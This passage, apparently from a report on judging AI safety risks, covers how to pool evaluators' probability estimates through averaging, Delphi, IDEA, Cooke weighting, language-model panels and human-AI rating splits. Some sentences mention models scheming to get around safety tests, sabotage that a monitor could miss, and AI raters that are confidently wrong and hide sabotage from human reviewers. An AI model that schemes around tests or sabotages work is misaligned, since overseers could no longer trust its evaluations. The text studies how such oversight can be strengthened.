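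Averaging also works poorly when evaluators have different evidence. Nina, who looked at code, and Omar, who looked at network records, both gave a 70% probability of sabotage to the same 25 sessions. Any average of their estimates is 70%, but 23 of the sessions (92%) contained sabotage. Rae and Alexander cite research in which averaged probabilities matched reality better after the researchers moved them towards 0% or 100%. For a small risk, however, this correction lowers the estimate. A common version raises the pooled odds to a power, and a power of 1.5 would turn the 8% above into less than 3%. A manager should not do this unless her group's pooled estimates on questions with known answers have been too close to 50%.

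### Asking for reasons before pooling

Wei should explain his 40% before anyone pools it with the other estimates. He may be counting any leak of code as a "serious incident", in which case he has answered a different question and should answer the original one. Or he may know that the monitor is switched off at weekends, in which case Rosa and Sam should move their estimates towards his. Either way, the average of 16% is unlikely to be right. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such forecasts, points out that nobody would take seriously an 80% chance of aliens landing without asking for the evidence.

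In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts read the same briefing, and each privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasoning behind unusual estimates. The experts privately revise their answers, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to the most senior person. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) says that a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

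The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a conversation. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out the steps:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the problem alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The organisers combine the estimates and show the experts the results.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
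5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these.

The experts don't have to agree, because the organisers combine their estimates. Suppose that Rosa, Sam and Wei settle what "serious" means, Wei tells the others about the weekends, and they revise their estimates to 6%, 8% and 20%. The median is now 8%, the geometric mean of the odds 10% and the average 11%, so the choice of rule now makes little difference.

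Discussion improves an estimate only if people who are right are more persuasive than people who are wrong. Rae and Alexander note that this is true of riddles, whose answers are obvious once somebody says them, but not of risk estimates. Groups may adopt the most confident member's view. This works when most people know the answer, but when most are wrong, the least confident person is more likely to be right. Rae and Alexander recommend that groups share information as well as estimates, make sure somebody states the minority view, and give everyone time to reconsider.

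An organisation can test whether discussion improves its evaluators' judgements. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, which used the protocol remotely to make estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers could later compare these estimates with what happened. AI evaluators could similarly forecast benchmark results, and the organisation could check whether their estimates after discussion were more accurate than their private first ones.

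### Weighting evaluators by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical" method gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: one that she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance:

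$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $s_i$ is the share of true values that fell in band $i$, and $p_i$ is the share that should have. The variable $\chi^2_3$ has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The full method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges.

Suppose the three evaluators answer 20 such questions and give equally narrow ranges.

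| Evaluator | True values in each band | Calibration score | Estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 2% |
| Sam | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Wei | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 40% |

Weighting their estimates by these scores gives about 4%, and Wei's estimate has almost no effect. If Sam and Wei had swapped records, the result would have been 32%. Luck also affects the weights, because even perfectly calibrated evaluators get scores spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. One of them could easily receive several times the weight of another who is just as good.

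Critics of the method say that the known questions mostly test skill at expressing uncertainty, so a well calibrated person who knows little could outweigh an overconfident specialist who knows a lot. According to Rae and Alexander, Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reflect calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration won't carry over to the real questions. But Kelly and Mandel's study gives some reason for doubt, so an organisation should choose known questions that closely resemble the real ones.

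The method also assumes that good and bad records reflect lasting differences between people. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) uses 49 studies to examine the opposite view, the Random Expert Hypothesis, which holds that experts differ only by luck. It randomly shuffles the answers among the experts in each panel. If the hypothesis were true, the differences between experts would be as large after shuffling as before. An organisation with enough answers from its own evaluators could run the same check before weighting their judgements.

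Cooke's later work gives two reasons for caution about simpler methods. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) finds that agreement among experts does not predict how well their panel performs. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) shows that experts' best guesses about quantities are occasionally so far off that averaging more of them may not make the result more stable. This matters less for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, than for estimates such as the number of attacks or the cost of the damage.

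### When expertise deserves extra weight

Rae and Alexander consider three reasons why an expert might forecast better than other people: she has private information, she understands what causes the outcome, or she is good at forecasting in general. They doubt that experts have useful private information about major accidents, because past accidents are too few and too different to learn from. When experts make judgements that go beyond their data, they may give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. In one experiment, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people, even on familiar questions about death rates.

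They conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms". A chemist's opinion on whether instructions would produce a toxic gas qualifies, and a security engineer's opinion on whether a monitor can detect a certain kind of change probably does too. Whether the model will cause a catastrophe within five years depends on how companies, criminals and governments behave, and knowing how neural networks work doesn't help much in predicting that. So an organisation should give specialists extra weight on the parts of a safety case they understand, but not on the final probability.

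General forecasting skill might be the exception. Rae and Alexander accept that superforecasters did well, but suggest that these volunteers may have been better informed about politics and current affairs. They see no way to identify good forecasters except by past performance, and there is too little past performance to go on for rare disasters.

They are also sceptical of elaborate ways of combining opinions. Researchers had published more than thirty papers on one such technique, Bayesian belief networks, for estimating maritime risks from expert opinions, and none showed that it improved accuracy. A complicated method can still make managers more confident, so it may leave an organisation worse calibrated than a simple average would.

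### Human panels on AI risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts between September and November 2025. Each expert considered only those of the 24 risks they knew about and, for each one, divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. In later rounds, they saw the distribution of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and could revise their own answers.

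On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no further measures. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how far the experts disagreed or how close they were to the truth. Saeri and colleagues say that their averages represent belief and not calibrated frequencies.

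Like Wei, the experts may also have been answering different questions. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic institutions, and an expert who pictured the financial loss could reasonably give a much higher probability than one who pictured the deaths. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their experts may have been unusually worried about AI, since some volunteered and all of them rated their own specialities. The experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and more rounds would not necessarily have changed that.

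Two panels may reach different answers to the same question. Lorenz and Fritz describe a 2025 study by Murray and colleagues in which cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that someone with access to an AI model of a given ability would succeed in developing malware. Two panels considered the same five levels of ability, and their average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. A developer that happened to hire the more optimistic panel could get a noticeably more favourable result.

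### Panels of language models

Some researchers have replaced the experts with language models, which are cheap enough to consult repeatedly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) wanted a probability for each claim in an argument that a model could not help cybercriminals. They found numerical confidence hard to establish. For a fragment with seven components, 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each. This is a more severe version of the problem described earlier with ten claims. But they thought trying to produce the numbers improved the safety case.

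Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities, saw a summary of each other's answers and revised them, for up to five rounds. The final estimate gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds. (This rewards stubbornness as much as knowledge.)

On 100 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who in some cases had more recent information. But the panel also gave less extreme probabilities, and cautious forecasts can be well calibrated even if they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones, as evaluator A showed. Barrett and colleagues then asked about eight possible flaws in the safety case. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that models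 scheme to get around the tests, at 19%. Across ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was only 4 to 7 percentage points, so the method is reproducible, but its estimates could still be wrong.

In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, a panel of five copies of a model, each with a different professional persona, predicted how well an AI agent had done on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and real results was 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 points. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two, so the panels were using real information about those agents and benchmarks.

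These predictions came from a single round, so they do not show that exchanging reasons helped. The panellists were also predicting results similar to others already on the list, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a disaster. Their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals.

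The main worry about such panels is that their members make the same mistakes. If the errors of 50 copies had a correlation of 0.9, the panel would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent evaluators. Giving the copies different personas does little to prevent this. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's comparisons, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points before they saw each other's answers and by 0.5 afterwards. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards.

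Using models from different companies may not be enough either. One question asked how much victims of ransomware pay, and the briefing gave an average payment of $550,000 and noted that 30% of victims pay. Four of the five GPT-5.1 panellists and four of the five Claude panellists multiplied these numbers and started from about $165,000. The human experts had all understood that the question was about victims who pay. The one Claude panellist who read it correctly started at $575,000 but dropped to $275,000 after seeing the group's summary, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The one GPT-5.1 panellist who read it correctly kept its answer and explained the misunderstanding.

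But reproducibility also allowed the researchers to find and fix this mistake. They read the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran the panels again, after which every panellist's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. The original GPT-5.1 run had cost about $11 and taken 11 minutes, and nobody could reconvene a human panel so easily. A language-model panel may therefore be most useful for finding ambiguous questions before the human experts meet. If an organisation also wants the panel's numbers, it should use models from several developers, keep the first-round answers and report how far the models differ. It should also exclude the model under evaluation and its close relatives, which may share the flaws the panel is supposed to assess.

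### Dividing the work between people and AI

AISI's open question about giving confident raters more weight covers two methods. Developers could discount individual judgements that a rater is unsure of, or discount all judgements from poorly calibrated raters.

An organisation that weights judgements by confidence without checking calibration gives overconfident raters the most influence. Suppose one rater is 95% sure that an answer is dangerous, and two others are each 70% sure that it is safe. If they have independent evidence and started from even odds, the first rater's evidence gives odds of danger of 19 to 1, and the other two raters' evidence together gives 9 to 49. Multiplying these gives about 3.5 to 1, or a 78% probability of danger, so the first rater's view prevails. But if the answers she is 95% sure are dangerous are in fact dangerous only 70% of the time, the combined probability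 should be 30%.

The same problem arises when some of the raters are AI systems. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues distinguish rater assistance, in which an AI points out possible flaws to a person, from hybridization, in which people and AI rate separately and the organisers decide whose rating to use for each item. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI rated factual accuracy better than people did. Assistance improved people's ratings, but not enough to beat the AI. The researchers got better ratings than either people or the AI alone only when they used the AI's confidence to choose between human and AI ratings.

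Using an AI's ratings where it is confident and people's ratings elsewhere can be more accurate than using either alone. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI correctly rates 95% of the 700 answers it is sure about and 60% of the 300 it isn't, while people correctly rate 82% of the first group and 75% of the second. The AI alone gets 84.5% right and people alone get about 80%. Using the AI's ratings for the 700 and people's for the 300 gets 89% right.

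*Human-AI Complementarity* stresses that the AI rater has to be well calibrated. If it is confidently wrong about one kind of sabotage, no person will see those cases. The organisers should therefore send people a random sample of the ratings the AI is sure of, along with some planted flaws, and adjust the division of work when the models change. Assistance is also risky because, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which could make her presence pointless.

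### Training, selection and pooling

An organisation can train its evaluators, select the best ones or pool their judgements. In the Good Judgment Project, less than an hour's training improved Brier scores by roughly 6% to 11%. Rae and Alexander cite a 1989 review in which combining forecasts always improved accuracy and often beat the best individual. These results come from different tasks, so they do not show which approach is best. To show how the approaches interact, the table gives Brier scores for the three evaluators who are right 80% of the time and claim 99% confidence. It assumes that training teaches them to say 80% without making them right more often.

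| Approach | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained evaluator | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| One trained evaluator | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| One better evaluator (right 90% of the time, claims 99%) | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Average of three untrained evaluators | 0.094 | 0.196 |
| Average of three trained evaluators | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| Three trained evaluators, multiplying their odds | 0.085 | 0.194 |

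Selecting the better evaluator works well here because she makes half as many mistakes as the other, but identifying her takes about 100 questions with known answers. Pooling the evaluators' judgements requires no known answers, which is a great advantage in AI safety, but it can't correct mistakes they all make.

If evaluators make independent mistakes, averaging the judgements of three trained evaluators gives a worse score than averaging those of three untrained ones. When each trained evaluator is correctly 80% confident in the same answer, their average is still 80%, although their agreement justifies 98.5%. Multiplying their odds corrects this, but if they make identical mistakes, it restores nearly all the overconfidence training removed. Before choosing a rule, the organisation should give its evaluators the same seeded items and count how often they are wrong about the same ones.
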